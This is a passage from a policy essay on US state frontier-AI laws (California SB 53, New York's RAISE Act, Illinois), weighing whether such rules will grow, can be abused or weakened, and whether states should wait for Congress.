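Opponents of small early rules often expect them to grow, and in this case they have some evidence. California passed SB 53 without an audit requirement, and about nine months later Illinois passed much the same law with one. Winter and Bullock openly describe audits as the next step after reporting. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also states that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that additional legislation may then be needed. A company just below the revenue threshold can reasonably take this as a warning that it may be regulated later.

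But duties have also shrunk, as when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only with amendments that cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the amendments also brought the act closer to California's law. Adding duties is not a flaw in itself either, since a government should ask for more if it learns that AI is more dangerous than it thought.

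A more serious objection is that governments could misuse flexible powers. Winter and Bullock discuss the worry that a government with such powers will look for reasons to use them, and reply that elected officials should supervise the agencies. This is not very reassuring after June 2026, when a member of the president's own cabinet took two of Anthropic's models off the market without a public explanation. Winter and Bullock's better answer is to choose powers that are hard to abuse. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, and they doubt that a government could do much harm by being very good at testing models. Reporting rules are safer than a power to block models, though an official could still use them to harass a company.

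Rules that are easy to improve are also easy to weaken. The Commerce Department's reporting rule never took effect, because the Trump administration abandoned it after revoking Biden's order. The states' equivalence clauses could also weaken their rules. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal guidance document if a state agency decides that the document is at least about as strict as the state's own law. A sympathetic agency could accept a weak document, and the public might hardly notice. Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by making the basic duties harder to change than the technical details.

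Companies cannot plan around a rule that may change every few months. A developer that has spent a year preparing a training run will not want to learn in the last week that the model needs a different kind of test. A government could promise a year's notice of any change, but GLM-5.3 became public less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so notice periods suit routine changes to paperwork much better than emergencies. This problem is smallest for disclosure rules, because a company can change its safeguards and then describe the new ones.

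### A bird in the hand

Some critics of state laws say they would support a well-designed federal law instead. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), Salib defended the original RAISE Act against this argument. He replied that preferring a federal law makes sense only if critics can describe a better law and have reason to believe that Congress will pass it. He pointed out that a first state law cannot create a patchwork by itself, and that other states might copy it. If they passed badly conflicting laws, Congress could still override them. He expected no federal AI safety law soon, and thought even four years was far too long to wait.

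The states did largely copy each other, and Congress has still not passed a frontier law 18 months after Salib wrote. His forecast looks less likely to hold in 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance to pass a modest law.

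A federal proposal is not necessarily better than the state laws it would replace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework suggested so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

Salib's argument is persuasive for a low-cost law that a later Congress can replace. If California had waited for Congress, it would have had no frontier AI law by December 2026. Instead, it has nearly a year's experience with one. But the copying that Salib hoped for can spread mistakes as well as good rules. California defined a reportable incident so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face may not have counted, and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition. Correcting it will now take a vote in each state or a federal law.
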